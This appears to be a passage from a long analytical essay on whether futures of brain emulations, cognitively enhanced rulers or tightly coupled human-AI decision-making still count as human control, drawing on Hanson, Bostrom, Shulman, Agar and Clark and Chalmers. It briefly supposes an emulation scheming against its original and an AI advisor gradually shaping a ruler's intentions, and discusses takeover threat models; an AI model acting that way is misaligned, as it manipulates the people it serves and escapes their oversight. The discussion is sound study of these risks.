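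At such wages, small differences in productivity determine who can afford to exist. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. If there are eight billion people to choose from, that is one person in eight million, which would make the ems about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. They would tend to be smart, married, religious, conscientious and agreeable, to get up early, and to work perhaps 12 hours a day. Most of the work would go to "spurs", copies that start with the working day and end or retire when it is over, so a clan whose members find this upsetting would do badly.

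The biggest change in values might come from the choice of whom to copy, before any em's values have drifted. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson underestimates this, and argues in Econlib (2016) that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson bases much of what he predicts about ems on how humans typically behave, and those predictions would fail if the ems were copied from very atypical humans. Caplan adds that a world of ems would then differ much less from a world of AI than Hanson says.

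This is a good objection, and it also affects whether emulations should count as human. Carlsmith counted them as human because they inherit human motivations by default. A population of Caplan's workaholics would have inherited real human motivations, but only from a very narrow part of the human range. Hanson can reply that emulations would seem no stranger to us than we would to our ancestors, and that most would be glad to be emulations. On this view, their values would have changed, as values usually do. But their gladness is weak evidence that the change was good, because employers would have selected for it.

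The forecast rests on assumptions that may not hold. In a passage that Econlib reprints, Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing with each other. A union of ems that limited copying could keep wages up. Hanson also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which now looks very unlikely. The 2026 post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. If so, few employers would pay for ems, and wages would have little effect on which ems get copied. People might still copy themselves to gain votes or loyal soldiers, or out of vanity, and each of these motives would favour different values.

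### How fast selection could work

A small model shows how quickly copying could change a population. Suppose that 1% of ems care only about work, that the rest have ordinary human tastes, and that the work-only ems multiply 5% faster in each round of copying. The ratio of work-only ems to other ems starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each round. For the work-only ems to make up 99% of the population, the ratio has to reach 99 to 1, which is 99 × 99 = 9,801 times its starting value. The number of rounds is

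n = ln(9,801) / ln(1.05) ≈ 188.

If a round is one subjective month, this takes the ems almost 16 years. But if they run 1,000 times faster than biological people, it takes less than six calendar days, so the whole change could happen during a week-long parliamentary recess. The work-only ems reach half the population after about 94 rounds, or just under three calendar days.

The result is sensitive to the size of the advantage and the speed of the minds:

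| Advantage per round | Rounds from 1% to 99% | Time at human speed | Time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 188 | 16 years | 6 days |
| 1% | 924 | 77 years | 4 weeks |
| 0.1% | 9,195 | 766 years | 9 months |

A cap on the total population wouldn't help by itself. Only the ratio matters, so the takeover would happen just as fast if each new copy replaced an old one and replacement continued at the same rate.

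The model assumes that the advantage stays constant, that copies inherit values perfectly and never change their minds, and that nobody intervenes. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If 2% of the work-only ems regain an interest in something besides work each round and pass it on to their copies, the work-only ems level off at 58% of the population. If more than about 4.8% change their minds each round, the work-only ems slowly disappear. Drift in individuals can therefore slow selection, and a society that wanted to preserve interests other than work might benefit from giving its work-only ems time off.

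A tax that cancelled the 5% advantage would stop the process. Bostrom proposes a similar policy of taxes on outsourcing and subsidies for the kinds of minds we value. One country can't do this alone, because if it taxes its most productive ems and its neighbour doesn't, the neighbour's economy grows faster and selection starts again between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a machine or a stable alliance.

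Preventing work-only minds from arising wouldn't be enough either. Bostrom thinks some people alive today would happily upload, copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, so the 1% already exists.

### Superorganisms

Willingness to die for one's copies might spread even faster than love of work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

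People work much better when they are fresh. A superorganism can save an emulation at its most productive moment, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start another, so that its copies always work at their best. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times over on short tasks. An emulation that feared deletion would try to escape instead. A superorganism can also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best student as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It can use the same method to test changes to the brain software that mimic drugs or surgery, though most would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid emulations that care about their own survival.

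Shulman argues that willingness to be deleted isn't hard to find. Someone who shares Parfit's view of survival might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, if a copy made the night before carries on. Others might accept deletion the way soldiers accept death for their country.

Shulman gives the example of a war between two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who want to live. Either could destroy the other in a first strike, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. The individuals would be deterred, since each would face a 90% chance of death. The superorganisms could replace their losses with new copies and might regard the war as routine.

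In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that shared values are harder to maintain than Shulman supposes. He argued that loyalty, in nature and in business, is strong in small groups but not in large ones. A mind may not be able to store its values separately from everything else it knows, so parts of a large system that adapt to different tasks will tend to develop different values too. He also argued that ems could get most of the benefits of shared values without devotion. Before copying, they could agree to start with certain resources and to end when they can no longer pay their way, and property rights and contracts would then be enough.

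Hanson's reply is a strong argument against the idea that superorganisms would grow until one covers the world. It is a weaker argument that ems would keep human attitudes to death, because the ems he describes already accept spurs that end after a day. On either account, the ordinary human reluctance to be deleted would become rare.

### Merged minds

Minds could be merged as well as copied, and Sotala and Valpola describe how in *Coalescing Minds* (2012). The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200–250 million nerve fibres, and cutting them can produce two separate streams of thought. Sotala and Valpola suggest doing the reverse by connecting different people's brains. They estimate that this would need at least millions of connections, whereas the implants they cite had around a hundred. Another route is an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that grows together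 with it over months or years and can then be linked to other people's exocortices. Connecting two uploads on the same computer would require only software.

Some minds would have good reasons to merge. By merging, an economist and a physicist could notice connections that neither would have thought to look for, and two allies could be certain of each other's loyalty. But merging may also create new preferences that no one could have predicted. Sotala and Valpola give the example of two minds that merge to promote communism and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They may want to split, although by then each may remember having been the other.

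Selection could make merging common even if most people dislike the idea. Suppose the best worker in a profession is 0.1% better than the second best and is willing to make any number of copies. Every employer might choose the best worker, so a tiny difference in skill could become a multimillionfold difference in numbers. Real employers can rarely measure skill that precisely, and many would want some variety, since identical workers make identical mistakes. But if merging gives minds that don't care about personal identity even a moderate advantage, they could come to dominate. In the extreme case, Sotala and Valpola think it might make more sense to talk about the position of a *preference* than of the minds that hold it. There would then be no particular person or group to classify as being in control.

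### Freezing values instead

The same technology could also make values more stable than they have ever been. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and successors interpret the rules differently. A state run by emulations could store copies of its founder in many places and use error correction to keep them identical. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that digital minds would make it possible to store a wide range of complex values this way. They think institutions could easily become so stable that only worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action could interrupt them.

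Shulman's earlier essay explains how a government might use this. The government would test one emulation exhaustively, with staged situations and direct inspection of the software, until it was sure of the emulation's loyalties. It would then make billions of copies to staff the army, the police and the civil service. After a short period of work, each copy would be replaced by a fresh one from the same saved state, leaving too little time for its loyalties to change. There could be one official for every other resident. Shulman notes that such a state could enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Resets could also help rival states trust each other, because each could admit joint teams of inspectors and then return them to a saved state so that they took no secrets home.

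Freezing a mind to stop it from drifting also keeps it from learning much. Suppose the state resets the trade minister every evening to the morning of her inauguration. Ten years later she still has the values that voters chose, but she has never heard of most of her trading partners' current leaders, and she depends on whoever briefs her each morning. The state could instead save a new version of her every month, but that would save the month's drift along with the experience. Hanson makes a related point about superorganisms. If copies adapt to different jobs, there may be no way to merge what they learned into a single template, so a system built on one template would innovate less.

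Values should therefore drift where several powers compete, where learning and risky edits give an advantage, and where no one can control copying. Shulman describes an edit that raises productivity but also raises the risk of insanity or a change of values. A superorganism that refuses it may fall below subsistence, so everyone adopts it. Values should stay frozen where one power, or a stable alliance, controls the hardware and has no serious competitor, because it can then survive being inefficient. There might also be a mixed outcome after a conflict. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds could permanently and verifiably commit themselves to an alliance. Some with human tastes might join the winning side early enough to get a permanent guarantee.

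The timing of a lock-in also matters, because it preserves whatever values are in power when it begins, and these may not be the values of the people who were first scanned. In the model with a 5% advantage, about half the ems would care only about work if a world government froze the population on the third day, and almost all of them would if it waited until the sixth. Shulman therefore recommends carefully selecting and testing the earliest emulations, while their values are still close to ours.

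### Whether emulations would be safer than designed AI

Some researchers hope emulation could be a safer route to superintelligence, because an emulation starts with a person's values and engineers don't have to work out how to specify them. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* uses uploading as an existence proof, since someone could in principle scan their brain and run a faster copy, which would be a more capable agent that wants almost exactly what they want.

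Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with other AI, and argues that they could also give researchers more time to work on safety. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leading project in an AI race had a similar lead, and its researchers ran as emulations at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before anyone caught up. Salamon doesn't think a world of emulations would be stable, since emulated researchers could also design other AI faster than we can, but she thinks it would probably improve our chances.

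The 4,000 years are an advantage, but it is hard to be confident that a research team would keep its original goals over a period about as long as recorded history. Resets would keep the team's goals fixed, but the researchers would forget their results and have to read them in the notes.

Power and isolation might change an emulation much sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an uploaded person, very powerful and disconnected from humanity, could accidentally damage their own values while trying to become smarter. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* mentions that an emulation might plausibly scheme against its original if the original forced it to work constantly. This might not require any change in values, since plenty of decent people would do the same. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*,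 adds that humans are often not very nice to begin with, and that copying someone's values might take higher fidelity than copying their ability to do a job.

These are serious risks, but *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* judges that a true emulation would probably be worth them, given how dangerous other AI might be. Its main objection is that researchers would learn to emulate parts of the brain, such as the way it learns, before they could copy a whole person, and AI companies could then use those parts in systems that aren't human at all. On this view, solving nearly all of the problem would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad, and most projects that make any progress will stop in that range.

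Machine learning makes this worse. Researchers who can't measure some process in the brain might train a substitute until the whole model performs well. A substitute that performs well is much easier to find than one that also works the way a human brain does. The resulting emulation might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else as its artificial way of learning changes it. According to Eth, Bostrom considers AI based loosely on the brain less safe than either a faithful emulation or AI designed from scratch.

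Others think the danger is smaller. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because copying a brain doesn't necessarily require understanding its algorithms. One commenter on the post on net harm agrees with most of it but thinks mapping the wiring of whole brains would do more good than harm. The post acknowledges that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far. AI has also advanced so quickly without copying brains that partial emulations would probably add less danger now than ten years ago.

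That speed also weakens the hopeful case, because emulation has to arrive in time to be useful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls the safety case weak and finds most of the value in one narrow scenario, where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. A moratorium lasting decades would need an authority able to police the world's large computers. The same authority could decide who makes copies and how many, so it would be well placed to stop the selection Bostrom worries about, or to freeze whatever values it liked.

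## Rule by cognitively enhanced people

Some people who want a moratorium on advanced AI would use the time to raise human intelligence instead of copying brains. If they succeeded, a few very clever people might rule the world. All four criteria would count these rulers as human unless the changes to their bodies were extreme.

Rule by cognitively enhanced people might not count as human control, because the people they govern might be unable to catch the rulers' lies or judge when to remove them. How serious this problem is depends on the size of the enhancement, and estimates range from a few IQ points to a few hundred.

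### How large the gains could be

Couples can already buy embryo selection. In vitro fertilisation usually produces several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of each one and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants, and the couple implants the embryo with the highest score. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain in IQ points is roughly

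gain = m × b × 15/√2.

Here m is how far the best embryo's score is above the average embryo's, in standard deviations (1.54 for ten embryos). IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the √2 accounts for siblings differing less genetically than strangers do. Finally, b measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the score is linked to intelligence.

Most of the disagreement has been about b. In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed a nearly ideal score, with b at about 0.7, and estimated a gain of 11.5 points from the best of ten embryos and about 24 from the best of a thousand. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* extended their work and put the upper limit for the best of ten at 9 points. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that the scores available at the time would give a gain of about 2.5 points.

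Scores have improved since then. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a company's new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that tests within families are essential because embryo companies sell comparisons between siblings, and a score that works among strangers may partly reflect wealth or ancestry. Among the British pairs, a sibling whose score was one standard deviation higher did 0.36 standard deviations better on a short reasoning test. After correcting for the test's unreliability and adding a smaller American sample, the researchers estimated b at about 0.45. With that value, the formula gives about 7 points for the best of ten embryos and 5.5 for the best of five.

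This may be optimistic. The company keeps its method secret, although the researchers report that a score built from public data supports their main conclusions. The new score was about two-thirds as strong among African Americans as among European Americans. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* warns that scores for cognitive traits often lose much of their power within families. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, reports that most evidence on this kind of screening comes from modelling rather than clinical outcomes.

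According to an August 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report cited in a UC Davis magazine, parents, many of them from the tech elite, were already paying up to $50,000 for services that included promises to screen embryos for IQ. Live Science (2026) points out that there is no agreed standard for when the science is accurate enough to use, and that companies face few requirements to disclose the studies behind their products. Even if the companies are right, a gain of 7 IQ points is less than the usual difference between two siblings, and nobody thinks a difference that small makes someone a new kind of ruler.

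Much larger gains would need other methods. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen surveys them in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), with the goal of creating many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average. About one person in a trillion would be that intelligent by chance. Benson-Tilsen's favoured method is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants linked to high IQ. Technicians could produce such a cell by editing stem cells, or by selecting among cells over several rounds. If existing scores that predict intelligence from DNA have a correlation of about one-third with it, raising a score by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points.

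With average parents, this gives a child with an IQ of 150, well short of the goal of 205 (seven standard deviations above average). Reaching 205 by the same method would require a correlation of about 0.7. The calculation also assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range where anyone has measured them.

| Method | Estimated gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, best of ten | About 7 IQ points | Few embryos, imperfect scores |
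| Germline engineering | About 50 points | Resetting the chemical marks that control genes in an early embryo |
| Gene editing in adult brains | At most 30–45 points | Reaching enough cells, after childhood learning has ended |
| Electrical links within or between brains | Unknown | Implants offer under 10,000 connections, and a major effect may need over a million |

Apart from the first row, these figures are Benson-Tilsen's, and they are rough. The survey's own summary is labelled a "table of made-up numbers".

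The blog essay *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) considers the most extreme version, in which artificial wombs and mass-produced eggs and sperm lead to people with IQs in the 300s. If each person cost $100,000 to create, spending on the scale of today's AI data centres, about $1 trillion, would pay for ten million a year, more than twice the number of births in the United States. An IQ of 300 is hard to interpret, because IQ scores rank people against each other and nobody has ever ranked near that high. But even if the programme only produced people with IQs of 150, it could create more of them in one year than the number of people alive today with an IQ of 150 or more, which is at most about 3.5 million.

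### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think humanity should stop developing superintelligence and consider making people smarter first. They explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe the alignment problem is solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only sounds clever, much as alchemists sincerely believed they were close to making gold. They think people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't.

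The plan relies on what enhanced people would want. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned", because even the smartest share everyone else's basic social motives, and slightly smarter people would have the same brain architecture and emotions. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they add that we have some chance of telling which people are truly kind and which are somewhat sociopathic. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but expect the problem to be manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, become smarter slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives.

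Benson-Tilsen supports enhancement for broader reasons. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), on human intelligence amplification (HIA), applies the "reversal test". Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. Millions of extra geniuses could also cure diseases and invent things, which would weaken the main argument for rushing to build AI.

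Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), which collects the reasons against enhancement, contains a good reply to the reversal test. Laws and customs have adapted to people of roughly present ability, so the present level might be special, and a rapid change in either direction could break the systems that restrain dangerous technology. Enhanced people might also go into AI research because it is lucrative and interesting. Progress on AI capabilities comes from many people trying many things at once, whereas alignment may need patience and wisdom that higher IQ doesn't supply. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

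The biosingularity essay goes further and argues that large numbers of enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Everyone else would come to depend on what amounts to a successor species, and we already know that humans can be selfish, scheme against each other and become worse with power. Engineers can copy an AI system, test it in thousands of situations, read much of its reasoning and restore an earlier version, but they can't do any of this with an enhanced person. Each enhanced person is also different, and an experiment on how genes affect character takes about 20 years because the baby has to grow up. The essay also argues that being biologically human doesn't give anyone special access to human values, because people learn most of their morality from their culture, and language models can learn from much of the same material.

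Part of this disagreement is about how much people would be enhanced. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a team of researchers somewhat smarter than the smartest people alive, while the essay describes millions of people far beyond that. "Pre-aligned" is a fair assumption for the small team, because people like Einstein have existed and wanted recognisably human things. We have no such evidence about people with an IQ of 300. The essay also concludes too quickly that if we can't align AI, we have no hope of aligning enhanced people. Parents often raise decent children without being able to read or edit their brains, so lack of control matters less when the starting point is good.

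The plan's greatest weakness is how long it would take. Benson-Tilsen concedes in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* that engineering future children is "almost totally useless" if human-level AI arrives within 15 years. The biosingularity essay allows 15 to 30 years to develop its methods and another 20 for the children to grow up. Given how fast AI is advancing, enhancement could come first only if governments stopped AI development for decades, as Yudkowsky and Soares also say. They want the AI companies shut down whether or not human enhancement goes ahead.

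### Adding one IQ point at a time

If a ruler with an IQ of 130 is human and 300 seems doubtful, where does the change happen? One argument holds that it never does:

1. An unmodified human ruler is human.
2. If a ruler is human, then a ruler who is the same in every way except for one more IQ point is also human.
3. So a human ruler stays human however many points we add.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is very plausible, since no one could detect a difference of one point, and it would be absurd if a government changed from human to non-human because its leader slept well before a test. But the argument has the same form as the puzzle of the heap, which was also a problem for Chalmers's argument that Dave survives the gradual replacement of his brain.

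Running the argument backwards shows the problem. Imagine a mind so far above ours that its rule over people would be like a farmer's rule over sheep, and suppose we agree that this isn't human rule in any sense worth having. Taking away one point of intelligence at a time never turns it into human rule, so we eventually conclude that rule by today's president isn't human either. Both arguments assume that one point never matters, yet they reach opposite conclusions, so anyone who accepts both starting premises has to give up that assumption.

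A defender of the species criterion would reject the second starting point, because that criterion ignores ability. That is consistent, but it makes the small steps unnecessary, since a ruler who gained 200 points at once would still be human. If ability does matter, small increases can each matter a little, and their effects add up. For example, if each point preserved 99% of whatever makes a ruler human, 200 points would leave only 13% of it.

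So the argument can't persuade anyone who isn't already convinced. There can also be clear cases without a sharp boundary. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) says that we could argue about whether a drug that lets someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds is a radical enhancement, but not about technology that lets them accelerate like a cheetah. A minister with 7 extra IQ points is clearly an ordinary human ruler. The clearest case at the other end would be a ruler who can no longer explain any decision to us and no longer feels fear, affection or shame. But more than that ruler's ability has changed. This suggests that the second premise may be true of intelligence alone but false of real enhancements, which could alter several things at once.

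The argument also doesn't account for whether everyone else is enhanced too. Suppose each generation is 5 points smarter than its parents. After 20 generations people are 100 points ahead of us, but nobody has ever lived under rulers much smarter than themselves. Now suppose only one family makes these changes. Its members take the same steps, but they end up 100 points above the people they govern.

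### Agar on losing what we value

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts *moderate* enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects *radical* enhancement, which raises them far beyond that. By this standard, embryo selection is moderate. Adding 50 IQ points to a child of average parents is also moderate, since people with an IQ of 150 already exist, but Benson-Tilsen's goal of seven standard deviations looks radical.

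Agar's 2010 book *Humanity's End* bases the objection on what he calls species relativism. John Danaher reconstructs it in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) roughly like this:

1. We should promote what we value, and avoid policies that might not.
2. Experiences and ways of life that members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who aren't human.
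4. So it may create beings whose lives lack value for us.
5. So we shouldn't pursue it.

Danaher thinks the first premise needs more work. It relies on the precautionary principle, which means little until someone specifies how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence must be, and how we should respond. These details matter because almost any policy *might* fail to promote our values.

The third premise depends on Agar's view that a species is a population whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders. He thinks radically enhanced people would probably stop having children with everyone else. Blackford answers that the barriers between the two groups would be mostly psychological, and perhaps no greater than existing barriers between social classes. Rich people in Hollywood, for example, tend to marry each other without becoming a separate species. Blackford also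 questions the second premise, because he doubts that humans share a detailed set of values to protect. Some people already resent their limits, and wanting to overcome them may be as human as any other desire.

A different argument, which Blackford considers more important, is that radical enhancement is a *transformative change*, meaning that it alters the standards by which we later judge it. Someone who becomes vastly more intelligent may be delighted with the result because she no longer cares about the friends and projects she gave up. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar argues that too much enhancement undermines human identity. He thinks we should judge enhancement by the values we have now, and that we care most about achievements we can imagine from the inside. A chess fan can follow a grandmaster's sacrifice and feel its boldness, but might get nothing from a game between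 players who each see a hundred moves ahead.

A review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* for the University of Notre Dame argues that computers have already enhanced our intellectual powers enormously by the standards of the late eighteenth century. Someone at that time who foresaw this could have condemned it on Agar's grounds, and would have been wrong. This is a good reply to the claim that greater abilities always make achievements worthless. It is less convincing about transformation, because owning a computer mostly doesn't change a person's loves and loyalties.

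Agar's worry also applies differently to people enhanced as embryos. An adult who takes a drug may lose her attachment to her old life, but a child who was always brilliant never had a different life. Any loss would fall on the parents who can't share her interests, and perhaps on the citizens she later governs. She might try to give them good lives and still close the football clubs and village schools because she can't see what anyone gets from them.

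### Buchanan on higher moral status

More alarmingly, enhanced people might matter more than the rest of us, so that they could rightly put their interests first. The philosopher Allen Buchanan is generally friendly to enhancement, and sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts of human nature if this doesn't endanger the good parts. In a 2009 article, *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, he argued that greater abilities probably wouldn't bring higher moral status.

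Buchanan's reason is that moral status seems to work as a threshold. Anyone who can understand reasons and answer for their actions is a person, and all persons count equally. A Nobel laureate reasons better than a bus driver but doesn't have a stronger right to life. If differences in ability above the threshold don't affect moral status now, further increases shouldn't either. It is also hard to say what a higher status would consist of, because persons already have rights that others may not override for convenience.

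Agar disagrees. A mouse has no idea that there is such a thing as a person, so our failure to imagine a status above personhood is weak evidence that there isn't one. We allow exceptions to people's rights in emergencies, and beings of higher status might then have a claim to be saved even if saving them harmed us. Agar concludes that creating them would be wrong, because ordinary people would suffer for it.

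The comparison with mice shows that we could be mistaken, but it gives no reason to think that we are. Even if Agar is right, having a stronger claim to be rescued doesn't give someone a right to rule. For example, we might rescue a child before an adult without thinking that the child should govern.

Buchanan is more worried that unmodified humans could lose some of their rights while keeping their equal status. We already stop children from signing contracts because they can't understand them. If enhanced people redesigned the economy so that only they could understand a mortgage, they might sincerely conclude that everyone else needed a guardian, without claiming that unmodified humans mattered less.

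### When an enhanced minority governs

Suppose the few hundred people from edited embryos, whose bills parliaments pass unread, advise every large government, and their last thirty economic plans have all worked. The thirty-first is 4,000 pages long and includes a change to the rules on military promotions that will give the group control of the army within ten years. No unmodified human notices the change, and the bill passes by a large majority.

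Rule by cognitively enhanced people is a human takeover by the ordinary definition, and the group has human weaknesses. Its members sleep, age and quarrel, and police can arrest them. They can't copy themselves, and a new member takes about 20 years to raise. They probably want money, admiration and good jobs for their children, and many laws already deal with these motives. An AI system might have none of these limits and might want something that existing laws don't cover.

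To the people they govern, however, the bill would look the same if an AI had written it. They can't check the reasoning or tell a mistake from a lie. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists both among the ways society could fail to regulate highly enhanced people, and adds that the unenhanced might lose faith that they have any say in their own future. In some respects these rulers would be harder to control than an AI. The biosingularity essay discusses what we would do if 10% of an enhanced generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Engineers could switch off or retrain an AI, but the options the essay gives for people are execution, life imprisonment and brainwashing.

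We already depend on experts we can't check, such as central bankers, without comparing them to AI. Few voters could find an error in a central bank's model, but other economists can, and some are eager to. This protection would survive enhancement if enhanced people worked for rival parties, newspapers and courts. It would fail if they stuck together, and Benson-Tilsen worries that a large early group might form a close community whose members check each other's flaws less.

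Greater intelligence also doesn't necessarily bring power. The most intelligent people today mostly don't govern anyone, and one commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post suspects that strategic ability has surprisingly little to do with IQ. An extra 50 IQ points might make a generation excellent at mathematics without making them good at winning elections. A small enhanced group would be much more dangerous if it also controlled institutions that others had to obey, or AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials, as Nathan Reeves did without being enhanced.

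The size of the gap in ability matters more than the method that produced it. With a gap of 7 points, rule by enhanced people is ordinary politics. At 50 points, it resembles rule by the most gifted people alive today, whom rivals of similar ability can check. If the gap is so large that no one outside the group can evaluate anything it does, rule by the group is still human takeover, but defences that depend on understanding the rulers' plans will fail, as they would against a superintelligent AI.

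Wide access to enhancement would prevent such a gap, and *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that it would help the moral majority restrain people who misuse their abilities. Access would have to come early, since a first generation that reaches adulthood 20 years before anyone else has time to entrench itself. The same delay also gives everyone else 20 years of warning, which an AI takeover might not provide. A government could use that time to fund enhancement for poorer families and to ensure that some of the first enhanced children become auditors, judges and opposition politicians.

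## Who decides when a person and an AI system work as one

When a person and an AI system work as one, it can be unclear whose reasoning is behind a decision. With an enhanced ruler, people know whose reasoning it is, though they may be unable to check it. After ten years, Nathan Reeves changes almost nothing in the orders his AI advisor drafts. He is still a biological person who meets all four criteria for being human, so we can't use those criteria to determine whether his rule is human control. That depends on what he and the advisor each contribute.

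### Three kinds of coupling

An AI system can be coupled to a person in at least three ways:

- *Carrying out an intention*: the person decides what to do and the AI does it. A woman who can't move her arms decides to move a cursor to the left, and software turns her brain signals into the movement.
- *Inferring or completing an intention*: the person has a vague or partial intention and the AI fills in the rest. The woman wants to answer her brother's message, a chatbot drafts three replies, and she picks one.
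- *Shaping an intention*: the AI changes what the person wants. For a year, the chatbot's drafts are all slightly warmer than anything she would have written, and she ends up inviting her brother to move in.

When software only carries out a person's intention, it stays clear who is in control. The woman knew where she wanted the cursor to go before the software did anything, so if it goes somewhere else, she can see the mistake. When an AI completes her intention, she has less to compare the result with. If she only wanted to say something friendly, all three replies fit, including the one that commits her to a visit in June. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) calls this kind of process "midtended" because it lies between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend beyond the person.

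The comparison stops working when an AI shapes an intention. The woman can check the invitation against what she wants now and it will match, but the AI helped shape what she wants.

An AI system that completes a person's intentions can gradually start to shape them, even if nobody plans it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI help already "subtly guides" what people create by suggesting phrases and influencing their taste. This shift probably happened with Reeves and his advisor at some point in their ten years together, and neither Reeves nor his generals could say when.

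### Otto's notebook

One way to avoid asking which of them decides is to say that the advisor has become part of Reeves. The best-known argument for this kind of view comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the body.

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often turn the shape on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

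They then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. The notebook has four features that make this plausible:

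1. *Constant availability*: Otto always has it, and rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. *Easy access*: he can get the information without difficulty.
3. *Automatic endorsement*: he believes what he reads there without checking it.
4. *Past endorsement*: the information is there because he consciously accepted it earlier.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition is necessary. They also think another person can hold someone's beliefs, as the notebook does. For example, a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's beliefs, and perhaps even some of their desires. An advisor that has learned what Reeves likes could hold some of his desires in the same way.

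In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions, except for someone unusually trusting and reliant on computers. An AI assistant that is always on and has detailed information about its user comes much closer to meeting them. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark has since applied the extended mind to generative AI and concluded that such systems can in principle be part of a person's thinking. He recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that ensure delegating thinking improves people's own minds instead of degrading them. *Doom Researching* describes how a researcher might gradually delegate more to AI, first using it to convert a unit, then to summarise papers instead of reading them, and eventually to decide which questions matter and what to conclude.

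But good hygiene is hard to combine with automatic endorsement, because someone who checks what the AI tells them doesn't treat it as Otto treats his notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that nobody should automatically endorse a language model's output, so a person who uses one well is consulting it rather than extending their mind into it. The paper instead uses the term "AI extenders", from the researchers Hernández-Orallo and Vold, for systems that add to a person's abilities without requiring blind trust. Unlike a notebook, an extender adapts and has abilities of its own, so its user can lose the ability it replaces, come to depend on it, or be manipulated through it.

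### The demon that passes the test

Otto automatically endorses what he reads in his notebook, which makes it part of his mind but also makes him easy to control. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto who walks to 51st Street because his notebook lists the museum there. They use the example to show that beliefs can lie outside the head, but it shows equally well that anyone who changes the address in Otto's notebook can send him to the wrong street.

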